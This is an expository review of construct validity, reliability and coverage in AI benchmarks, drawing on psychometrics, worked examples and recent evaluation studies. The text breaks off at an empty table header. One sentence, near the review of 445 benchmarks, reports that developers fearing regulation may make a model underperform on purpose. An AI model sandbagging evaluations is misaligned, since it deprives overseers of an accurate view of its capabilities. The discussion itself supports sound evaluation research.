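# Construct validity and domain coverage in AI benchmarks

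## What a benchmark score is taken to mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to learn about an AI model. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of items the model answered correctly. People mostly use this number to draw broader conclusions about the model. Developers cite it as proof of coding or reasoning ability, and regulators can use it to sort models by risk. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the degree to which evidence and theory support such conclusions.

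Suppose a model solves 450 of the 500 problems on a mathematics test, and somebody concludes from its 90% score that it is good at mathematics. Each problem, together with its scoring rule, is an item. If the rule gives credit for any response whose final number matches the answer key, a wrong argument that ends in the right number gets full marks. The construct is the attribute that the test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly, in this case mathematical ability. The construct domain is the whole range of tasks and situations that the construct includes, which for mathematics presumably means writing proofs and finding other people's mistakes as well as computing answers. The claim is what somebody asserts on the basis of the score, and here it covers much more than the 500 problems.

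The measurement theorist Michael Kane divides the reasoning from test responses to a decision into steps. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. On a mathematics benchmark, an evaluator first scores the model's responses (450 out of 500, say), then generalises to similar problems, then extrapolates to mathematics as people use it, and finally makes a decision, such as letting the model mark homework. Each step has its own assumptions and can fail on its own. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, treats even the move from a model's observed error on a benchmark to its expected error as an inference, with conditions that researchers should state.

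Reliability, as distinct from validity, is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements whose differences should not affect the score, such as two runs of the same model on the same items.

### Attributes without a yardstick

Early testers considered a test valid for anything its scores correlated with. This works when the scores can be checked against a criterion, an outcome outside the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks but will use a block test if its scores predict something that matters to the business. The approach fails for attributes such as anxiety or intelligence, which have no single accepted criterion. For these, Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validation, in which the investigator states what the attribute is supposed to do, derives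 predictions from that, and checks whether the scores match them.

Their worked example starts with a questionnaire that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. Once someone claims that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations are possible, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator then collects more results and finds that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together these results make the ambition interpretation hard to defend, though no single result settled the question and a later one could reopen it.

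Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects a construct to observable behaviour, and to other constructs, a nomological network. On their account, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and at least some of those laws must involve observable things. Researchers also have to share the network. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not. "Reasoning" in AI has this problem today. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI constructs lack an explicit nomological network, so two people can agree on every number from a reasoning benchmark and still disagree about whether it measures reasoning.

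### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether a benchmark's items represent the domain. GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has some content evidence because experts in those fields wrote the questions. But as Salaudeen and colleagues note, the set may omit relevant topics and so overrepresent some subfields.

Criterion evidence comes from checking scores against an outcome outside the test. For GPQA, one could check whether models with higher scores also do better on real graduate exams or on later scientific work. The paper that introduced the benchmark compares models with human experts, a partial check of this type, but does not test whether GPQA accuracy predicts later performance.

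Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath, as its example. If both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other.

Discriminant evidence shows that a test correlates less with measures of other things than with measures of the same thing. If MATH scores tracked FrontierMath scores no better than they tracked scores on geography trivia, the agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks would be poor evidence that they measure mathematical ability, since a general ability to do well on benchmarks would explain it equally well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) runs this check on 56 benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark to a concept, then compares how similarly pairs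 of benchmarks rank the same models, within a concept and across concepts. It adapts a 1959 method by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, who were also concerned that two tests of different things may correlate because they share a format, such as multiple choice.

Correlations of this sort can put rough bounds on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, at least 16% of the creativity test's consistent variation has nothing to do with creativity. The same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, so creativity tentatively accounts for at least 36% of the variation. That leaves a wide range,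 from 36% to 84%, which further studies could narrow.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

By the 1980s, the traditional view was that content, criterion and construct validity were three separate types, and that a tester could substitute one for another. In *Validity* (1987), which later writers usually cite in its 1989 version, Messick argued that construct validity is the only type and that it needs several lines of evidence. These include evidence about content and criteria, because both bear on what a score means.

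Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), named two major threats to validity and thought both were present in every assessment. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a mathematics benchmark that contains only problems with short numerical answers leaves out proof. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores depend on something other than the construct. This can make items too hard, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such dense prose that poor readers fail it. It can also make them too easy, as in Messick's example of a reading test whose passage some readers already know well. A language model trained on a benchmark's problems and solutions has much the same advantage.

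One way to detect irrelevant variance is to examine the mistakes. Cronbach and Meehl observed that if many students lose marks on a mathematics test by misreading the questions, a low score no longer clearly indicates poor mathematical competence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, similarly recommends that benchmark builders analyse common failures and check whether they correlate with something other than the target ability.

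What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might well contaminate scores on a test of mathematical knowledge. The American association of mathematics teachers, however, had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that officially included communication. Whether a test should give marks for clear writing therefore depends on which definition it uses. If a benchmark score is reported without defining the construct, readers can't tell which skills should count towards it.

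### One score, several claims

So nobody can certify a benchmark as valid once and for all, because the same score can support one inference but not another. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl on this point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The first conclusion is a small inference, and Salaudeen and colleagues find it reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra. Their reason is weaker than they allow, since olympiad problems are designed to be solvable with school mathematics,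 but the conclusion is easy to check by giving the system the textbook questions. No comparable check exists for the second conclusion, because expert reasoning is a construct, and Salaudeen and colleagues think it includes common sense and adaptability, which an olympiad score does little to measure. A given system may well reason at an expert level, but its olympiad score alone is weak evidence that it does.

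Salaudeen and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Someone who wants to make a claim first asks whether its object is directly measurable, like accuracy on a particular textbook's questions, or a construct, like reasoning. (Salaudeen and colleagues call anything directly measurable a criterion, which is a looser use of the word than usual.) The next question is whether the benchmark measured that object or something else. If it measured something else, the last question is whether the inference goes directly from what was measured to the object of the claim or passes through a construct, as in "it solves olympiad problems, so it can reason mathematically, so it will do well on the textbook's questions".

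The answers determine what evidence the claim needs, and GPQA shows how quickly the bill rises:

- *Models can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.* The benchmark measures this directly. What remains is to show that the questions cover the three subjects fairly and that the result holds in other settings where someone wants to rely on it.
- *Models can accurately answer specialised scientific questions in general.* Now the score has to predict performance on questions of other kinds, including ones without four options to choose from, so criterion evidence becomes necessary.
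- *Models have general reasoning abilities.* This needs everything above plus convergent and discriminant evidence. Does GPQA accuracy go along with other measures of reasoning, and can anyone separate it from memorised knowledge? The benchmark's designers did compare models with people who had access to Google, which goes some way towards ruling out simple lookup, but those people worked under time limits that may have made the test harder for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

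Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues do not treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity, because they want to allow for scores that are useful without being well understood. If olympiad accuracy reliably predicted textbook accuracy, a user could rely on the prediction even if theorists still disagreed about what either test measures. The disagreement with Messick is partly about vocabulary, but it affects how much work one asks of a benchmark builder whose users only need a prediction.

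### The realist objection

Some theorists think this way of talking neglects the simple question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validity is a fact about the test and the world, and people gather evidence and weigh interpretations to try to find out whether a test is valid.

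A causal account of validity is appealing because correlations can mislead even when they form a tidy pattern. Larger models with more training tend to do better at many things at once, so scores on two benchmarks could correlate closely even if no common ability produced them. A causal account would rule out such cases, but it is hard to satisfy. For a mathematics benchmark, researchers would have to show that models have something that deserves to be called mathematical ability, and that differences in it produce the differences in scores.

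*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) considers how a defender of the causal account might meet its demands. One option is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal components that produce a model's behaviour. If researchers found a component that did mathematical work, and disabling it lowered mathematics scores but not other scores, that would be the right type of evidence. It would still not be enough, because a leaderboard compares different models, and a mechanism inside one does not explain why another scores ten points lower unless both have that mechanism or something that plays the same part. Another option is to accept that there is nothing to measure where the attribute required by the causal account does not exist, and to stop describing benchmarks as measures of capability. A defender could also settle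 for a weaker form of realism. The paper prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks as the best framework available.

Most of the AI work discussed here likewise treats validity as a property of score interpretations, which is sensible for people who have to decide today what a score supports. But it is also useful to ask the realist question of what would have to differ inside two models for their scores on a benchmark to differ. If we don't know, the benchmark's name is a hypothesis about what it measures.

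### Coverage maps

Content validity is the aspect of validity best suited to a table. A coverage map divides a construct domain into cells, for example by topic, skill or difficulty, and assigns each benchmark item to a cell. The map shows which cells have many items, few or none. It may also give each cell a domain weight, which is the share of the domain that the cell represents. Here is an invented map for the 500-problem test described at the beginning.

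| Cell | Items | Share of items | Domain weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, numerical answer | 210 | 42% | 20% |
| Number theory and counting, numerical answer | 150 | 30% | 15% |
| Geometry, numerical answer | 90 | 18% | 15% |
| Probability and statistics, numerical answer | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| Writing a proof | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Finding the error in an argument | 0 | 0% | 10% |

Cells that make up 30% of the domain have no items. If the model scored 90% in each of the four tested cells, which carry the other 70% of the weight, those cells contribute 63 points to a score for the whole domain. The untested cells could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so a model reported as scoring 90% at mathematics could score anywhere from 63% to 93% on the whole domain.

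A model that solved every algebra, number theory and geometry problem but failed every probability problem would also have 450 right answers, and its score for the whole domain would lie between 50% and 80%. Messick raised a related worry about placement tests, where strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others, so that the total score hides the weakness.

Weighting the parts of a domain requires deciding which parts are important. Messick lists job analysis, task analysis and the study of curricula as ways of finding a domain's boundaries, and he distinguishes between what is important because people in the field actually do it and what is important because it sets experts apart from everyone else. In mathematics, an analysis of accountants' work would put most of the weight on arithmetic and percentages, while a study of what professional mathematicians can do that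 students can't would put it on proof. Both weightings are defensible, and they would lead to different descriptions of how well the same 500 items cover the domain.

A coverage map addresses only content validity. A benchmark could have items in every cell, in perfect proportion, and still give inflated scores because the answers were in the training data, or fail to predict anything about real use. An item's label also doesn't guarantee that the item tests that skill. A model may solve a "geometry" problem by trying likely numerical answers. Because of this kind of problem, Messick asked for evidence about the processes people use on a task, in addition to expert judgement about its content. The map also depends on judgements about how to define the cells and sort the items, and a second person might sort the same items differently.

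## How a validity defect differs from a reliability problem

More data of the same kind reduces a reliability problem but not a validity defect. The untested cells of the invented mathematics test left a 30-point range of possible scores for the whole domain. If the test's makers write 5,000 more problems of the four types they already had, they will learn more precisely how well the model does algebra, but the range will still be 30 points wide because none of the new problems involves writing a proof.

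### Where the error comes from

Take a domain with several cells. Cell k has the domain weight wₖ, the weights add up to 1, and a model succeeds on a proportion pₖ of the tasks in the cell. The evaluator wants to know the model's success rate over the whole domain, which is the sum over all cells:

target = Σ wₖpₖ

The benchmark's items usually follow other proportions. If a share qₖ of them comes from cell k, and something unrelated to the construct, such as leaked answers, moves the score by an amount b, then

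score = Σ qₖpₖ + b + noise

and subtracting the target leaves

error = Σ (qₖ − wₖ)pₖ + b + noise

The sum is the coverage error, which corresponds to construct underrepresentation when some cells have too few items or none. The shift b corresponds to construct-irrelevant variance, although a shift of equal size for every model does not change the rankings. The noise comes from chance in which items were drawn from each cell and which answers the model gave. Rerunning the same items averages out the variation in answers, while adding items averages out both sources of noise, so quadrupling the number of items halves the noise's typical size. The other two terms do not depend on the total number of items, so adding items in the same proportions does not reduce them.

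Here is an example with four equally important cells, two of which the benchmark leaves out.

| | Domain weight | Share of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 25% | 70% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Cell 2 | 25% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cell 3 | 25% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cell 4 | 25% | 0% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Target | | | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| Expected score | | | 0.87 | 0.77 |

With 1,000 items, the standard error of model A's score is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1,000), or about 0.011, so the usual procedure gives a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.89. That interval is a good estimate of how model A would do on more items like these, but the target is 0.60, about 25 standard errors below model A's score.

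Model B is better over the whole domain, but the benchmark scores it ten points below model A. With only 100 items, model A would score higher about 96% of the time despite the noise. With 1,000 items, model B's chance of scoring higher falls to about two in a billion. Lengthening the test therefore improves its reliability but makes the wrong ranking more likely.

The effect of a coverage gap depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A model with a success rate of 0.7 in every cell would score 0.70 on these badly skewed items, the same as its target. The coverage error can't exceed the difference between the model's success rates in its best and worst cells, multiplied by the share of items that would have to move to other cells for the test to match the domain weights. Here half the items would have to move, so the limit is 0.35 for model A and 0.05 for model B. The actual errors are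 0.27 and 0.045.

The errors can also cancel out. If model B's developer had trained it on leaked items and this had added 12 points, model B would score 0.89 and win. The ranking would then be right by accident, so a ranking that agrees with experts' impressions is only modest evidence that a benchmark is sound.

### What a reliability coefficient measures

Testers usually express reliability as a coefficient between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in scores across test takers that isn't noise. They attribute that share to differences in "true scores". The term is misleading because a true score, such as Model A's 0.87, is only the average a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the test.

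The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of a test after someone makes it m times longer with items of the same kind. If the original reliability is r, then

new reliability = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Lengthening the test m times multiplies the variance of the true total scores by m², because each test taker's advantage recurs in every part. The noise variance grows only by a factor of m, because independent errors partly cancel. Quadrupling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.80 raises its reliability to 3.2 / 3.4, or 0.94. In the four-cell benchmark, all the new items would go into cells 1 and 2.

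Reliability limits validity in one way, because noise weakens correlations. The correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between their true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. So even against a perfectly measured criterion, a test with a reliability of 0.80 can't correlate above √0.80, or 0.89, and a test with a reliability of 0.25 can't correlate above 0.5. But the formula sets no minimum, so high reliability doesn't guarantee a high correlation. On the four-cell benchmark, the scores are nearly free of noise, yet they put models A and B in the opposite order from the targets.

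The coefficient also depends on which systems are tested. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analyses 350,000 judgements from benchmarks on which a language model grades other systems' open-ended answers. When the comparison was restricted to ten current frontier models, differences between systems accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four item sets. The items and graders were no worse than before, but the systems differed less from one another.

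Reliability problems of this sort are common. At the benchmarks' usual sizes, the smallest difference Anand could distinguish from noise was between 0.41 and 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median improvement Anand found in published papers was 0.28 points. Readers usually can't tell when a reported improvement might be noise, because only 16% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

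### When a coverage gap becomes sampling error

In generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, the line between reliability and validity depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score from one set of conditions generalises to other conditions that the researcher would have found equally acceptable. Each type of condition, such as the items, the prompt wording, the grader or the run, is called a facet. The researcher first varies the facets and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each, then uses those estimates to project how dependable the scores would be with, say, twice as many items or three graders.

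Anand applies this to AI systems graded by AI judges. For comparing systems, the error variance is

σ²(system × item) / items + σ²(system × judge) / judges + σ²(system × item × judge) / (items × judges) + σ²(remainder) / (items × judges × runs)

The second term is the extent to which particular judges favour particular systems. An evaluator with only one judge cannot reduce it by adding items. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, this limits the generalizability coefficient, the counterpart of a reliability coefficient, to at most 0.60 if the evaluator regards all nine of Anand's judges as acceptable. The limit is 0.80 if the evaluator would accept only the six current-generation judges. The second figure is more relevant to practice because Anand deliberately included a weak judge among the nine. Reliability therefore depends partly on which judges the evaluator would accept as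 substitutes.

Cells can be a facet too. Suppose the makers of the four-cell benchmark had picked two of the cells at random and written 500 items for each. Depending on the draw, Model A's expected score would be one of six values between 0.35 and 0.85, with an average of 0.60. The standard error would be about 0.16, fifteen times the one that the evaluator reported. Adding items in the chosen cells would barely reduce it, for the same reason that adding items does not reduce the error from relying on a single judge. But an interval based on this standard error would reflect the uncertainty that comes from sampling only two cells.

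Drawing every item at random from the whole domain is better still. A random sample of ten items misses at least one of the four cells about 22% of the time, and a random sample of 100 practically never does. Any remaining gap is due to chance, and the ordinary standard error accounts for it. With 1,000 such items, model A's score would average 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.015.

Most builders cannot sample this way, because nobody has a list of all the tasks in a domain like mathematics. A convenience sample uses items that already exist, and the reasons they exist can make them unrepresentative. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so scores on its problems would not predict how a model handles large numbers. The standard error does not account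 for this gap, because the large numbers were not left out by chance. If the makers of the four-cell benchmark used cells 1 and 2 because those items were easy to find, the 0.27 is bias.

Official guidance has started to reflect this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across a wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy usually needs a wider interval, but it still isn't the same as accuracy over the construct domain. For model A, "similar questions" are further questions from cells 1 and 2, and its generalised accuracy is 0.87.

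*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that when evaluators leave a facet such as the prompt or judge out of the calculation, ordinary 95% intervals contain the right value less often as the number of items grows. This happened in simulations and with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The intervals narrowed around a result that depended on one choice of prompt and judge. Messing's corrected intervals account for those choices and kept their 95% coverage. They don't correct for missing parts of the construct or for judges that are wrong, which Messing treats as validity questions that require outside data.

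### Sorting the disputed cases

Repeating a measurement reveals an error only if its cause varies between repetitions. This explains most disagreements about whether a defect is a problem of reliability or validity.

| Case | What repetition reveals | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Nothing under one wording; the spread of scores under several equivalent ones | Averaging over a sample of wordings, or limiting the claim to one |
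| Option order | Nothing with a fixed order; a preference for certain positions after shuffling | Shuffling the options and averaging |
| Wrong answer keys | Nothing, since the key rejects the same right answers every time | Expert checks, then correcting or removing items |
| Contamination | Nothing on the old items; a lower score on new items of the same type | New or private items |
| Biased automated judges | Nothing with one judge; disagreement with several, unless they share the bias | Comparison with human judgements, then changing the judge or its instructions |

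Prompt wording and option order are the easiest to treat as reliability problems, because an evaluator can easily vary them and usually doesn't care about any particular version. Their effects vary widely between studies. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompt wordings. But Messing also cites studies in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points and small changes to answer order moved models up to eight places in the MMLU ranking.

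Averaging scores over different wordings is legitimate only if the wordings all test the same thing. Messing requires equivalent prompts to have the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. A prompt that lets the model reason at length may well test a different ability from one that asks for an immediate answer, and the average of the two scores would be hard to interpret.

Wrong answer keys are different, because the correct key isn't just one of several acceptable options. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score 95%, and a score of 99% would suggest that the model has memorised the key. Wrong keys and other faults can be common. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of easy questions in families of close variants. After they removed families whose original question people found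 too hard, 251 families were left, and a quality check then eliminated 115 of those for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They had selected questions that at least one leading model failed, a filter that lets through faulty questions as readily as difficult ones.

With automated judges, adding repetitions can create false confidence. In a safety benchmark that Messing analysed, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Rerunning one judge would have missed nearly all of this variance. Anand initially found that 99.8% of repeated judgements were identical, because the service had stored the first response and kept returning it. An evaluator who did not notice this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

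Even real disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is right. When Anand's judges compared two answers side by side, they agreed so well about the systems that one judge was enough for a reliable ranking. But they also preferred whichever answer came first, so the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position. An evaluator can cancel this bias by presenting each pair in both orders. That would not remove a shared preference for, say, long answers, which the evaluator would need human judgements to find.

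Researchers do not agree on which benchmark problems concern validity and which concern reliability. Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* treats contamination, gaming and annotators' mistakes as problems of benchmark reliability. *Measuring what Matters*, on which Kearns is second author, treats contamination as a threat to the validity of the results. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), puts prompt sensitivity under validity, automated judges under reliability, and contamination in a category of its own.

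Kearns's usage makes sense if one treats each benchmark as one noisy measurement of a capability. Kearns argues that many mathematics benchmarks together should give a better estimate than any one of them "simply by the law of large numbers", and develops a statistical model for combining them. On this view, contamination in one benchmark is an error that the others average out. That works if the errors are independent, which is doubtful here because a developer that trains on large amounts of public web text may pick up the answers to many benchmarks at once. And if all the benchmarks ask for short numerical answers, averaging them still leaves proof untested.

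The usage in *Measuring what Matters* is more helpful for someone who has to act on a score. An evaluator who hears that a benchmark has a reliability problem will probably rerun it or add similar items, and neither helps if the answers have leaked or the answer key is wrong. "Reliability" is the better label for the effects of prompt wording and option order, provided somebody has varied them.

### Does validity multiply?

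AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often face more elaborate tests. Software may generate the tasks, a language model may play the customer, and a judge may decide whether the agent succeeded. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes that validity is lost at each stage and that the losses multiply:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how well the tasks match the ideal range of tasks, V₂ how closely results with simulated users agree with results with real users, and V₃ how closely the grader agrees with an independent reference. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, at most 42% of the "valid signal" remains. Caban calls the inequality a heuristic, not a proved theorem.

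The four-cell example can test the first factor, V₁, because Caban defines it exactly, as 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions of tasks. That distance is the share of items that would have to move to make the distributions match. V₁ is 0.5 for the four-cell benchmark whichever model takes it, but the coverage error is 0.27 for model A, 0.045 for model B and zero for a model that is equally good in every cell. V₁ does limit the coverage error, which is at most (1 − V₁) times the gap between a model's best and worst cells. But it can't show how wrong a particular score is or whether a ranking is reversed.

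Multiplication is also the wrong operation for biases. The terms in the error equation add and can be positive or negative, so a harsh grader can offset an easy set of tasks. Caban's intuition does hold for independent noise along a chain. If tasks with a simulated customer correlate 0.9 with real use, and the grader's scores correlate 0.8 with actual success on those simulated tasks, the scores will correlate 0.72 with real use, as long as the grader's errors are unrelated to the simulator's. But Caban's three quantities aren't correlations of this type, and V(total) has no independent definition, so no one can check whether the product is correct.

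Caban also cannot compute it for any of the five benchmark configurations in the paper. For τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, Caban sets V₁ at 0.62 because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, and then uses the same figure for the retail tasks. This figure measures free passes, which belong in b, and their effect again depends on the agent. They add 38 points to the score of an agent that does nothing, but at most 10 to the score of one that would have solved 90% of the tasks properly.

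V₃ is undefined for the benchmarks that grade by a fixed rule, such as running a program's unit tests, because there is no second rater to agree or disagree. Such a rule can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. Caban also cites a study in which this sort of text matching agreed with human annotators barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.049, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.835.

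Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation is more solid than the formula. Of these papers, 26 report no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban and three language models coded the papers independently and mostly agreed on this point (Krippendorff's alpha, also chance-corrected, was 0.834). They agreed much less on Caban's broader finding that about 80% of the papers use a missing, incomplete or unsuitable measure. The four raters' estimates of that share ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban also chose the papers to illustrate different failures, so neither figure describes the field as a whole. When a paper reports no agreement statistic, readers can't tell whether its grader is good or bad.

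### A reliable test of an unreliable model

People also call a model reliable when it succeeds every time, but this differs from the reliability of a test. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly is erratic, but it will score close to 50% each time it takes a 1,000-question test, so the test measures it reliably. Conversely, a model that always gives the same answer to the same question can get very different scores on two ten-question tests.

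*Humanity's First Exam* measures this second kind of consistency, the model's own. It has 544 questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%.

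A question scores 1 if the model answers it correctly in all six tries. If the model answers correctly in five, the question scores one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible ways to pick four tries contain no failure. The family's score is the product of its four question scores, so small differences in accuracy grow. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries must succeed.

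Some apparent inconsistency is steady failure on particular questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of wrong answers fell at random, it would answer a question correctly on all sixteen tries about 70% of the time. It actually does so 92.4% of the time, because it mostly fails the same questions repeatedly. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions with mixed results. Repeating a question is enough to reveal mixed results, but finding the steady failures also requires asking neighbouring questions.

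Whether run-to-run variation is noise depends on the claim. For measuring a model's average accuracy, it is noise, and more runs will average it out. But a company that wants to automate a task without supervision cares about the variation itself. If the company relies on single-try accuracy, its measure omits part of the construct, and extra runs won't fix that unless it scores them differently. Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure is less precise, though. Its 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is ±4.3 points, compared with ±1.5 for single-try accuracy, and several neighbouring models in the ranking are too close to separate.

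The 86% also doesn't measure how often models succeed on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues selected the questions to expose failures, although most of the 18 models came out after they had collected the questions. Human performance isn't a clear standard of comparison either. Individual raters answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models did on a single try, and the raters didn't have to get sixteen in a row.

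Coverage also matters in a benchmark that measures consistency. Kelly and colleagues planned 23 categories of question, but quality control removed every question from three of them, including calculations with dates and times. The mix of remaining categories affects which model ranks first. GPT-6.1 Terra beats Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the overall consistency measure by 76.4% to 68.9%, helped by a large lead on questions about images. On the 58 families that test mathematics, rule-following, reasoning and language, Gemini 4 Hydrogen leads by about 90% to 83%. The intervals overlap because there are so few families, so the reversal may be partly due to chance, but a user who never sends pictures would have little reason to follow the overall ranking.

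## A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

Calculating a benchmark's coverage error requires knowing how the model does in the cells the benchmark leaves out, and people rarely know this for real benchmarks. They can still check whether a benchmark's makers defined what they wanted to measure, where they got the items, and what evidence they gave for their claims. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a team led by Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute checked these things for 445 language-model benchmarks.

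### Criticism before counting

These complaints predate the review. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined ImageNet, which tests object recognition in photographs, and GLUE, which tests English understanding. Many researchers treated both as tests of general ability. GLUE's makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down to eight or nine tasks, mainly on practical grounds such as licensing, awkward formats and whether models still had room to improve. The chosen tasks left out pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence means, and the proper handling of negation. ImageNet had a similar problem, as 45% of its photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues called such collections "samples of convenience".

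They did not think adding items would help. They wanted benchmarks to return to well-defined practical tasks, like the speech recognition and machine translation tests of the 1980s, and wanted researchers to study broad abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors. This objection is strongest for constructs without an agreed boundary. Nobody can list everything that "understanding language" includes, so any map of its coverage will be open to dispute. School mathematics is easier to map because curricula list its topics.

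Two case studies can't show how common a problem is. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, can't either. It gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 by starting from well-cited critiques and following the citations. It included only publications mainly about problems with benchmarks and by default left out papers that introduced new benchmarks. Its nine categories therefore show which problems critics worry about, but not how many benchmarks have them.

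Eriksson and colleagues describe much that happens after a benchmark is published, which an audit of benchmark papers would miss. A benchmark can become a standard because a popular model came out alongside it. Companies have commercial reasons to optimise for the score, and a developer who fears regulation may make a model underperform on purpose. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that regulators need standard benchmarks less than they need a standard way to judge which benchmarks to trust. The codebook that Bean's team wrote is one candidate for that standard.

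### From 46,114 papers to 445

Bean's team began with 46,114 papers from six conferences on machine learning and language processing: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2018 to 2024, and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened the titles and abstracts and removed papers that did not create a benchmark, required something other than text and images, or had another main purpose. This left 522 papers, which 29 experts checked by hand, keeping 445.

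One expert read each paper and answered the codebook's questions about the phenomenon (the team's word for the construct), the task, the metric and the claims. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. A second expert independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. The last column below gives the chance-corrected agreement between the two.

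| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Concerns | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
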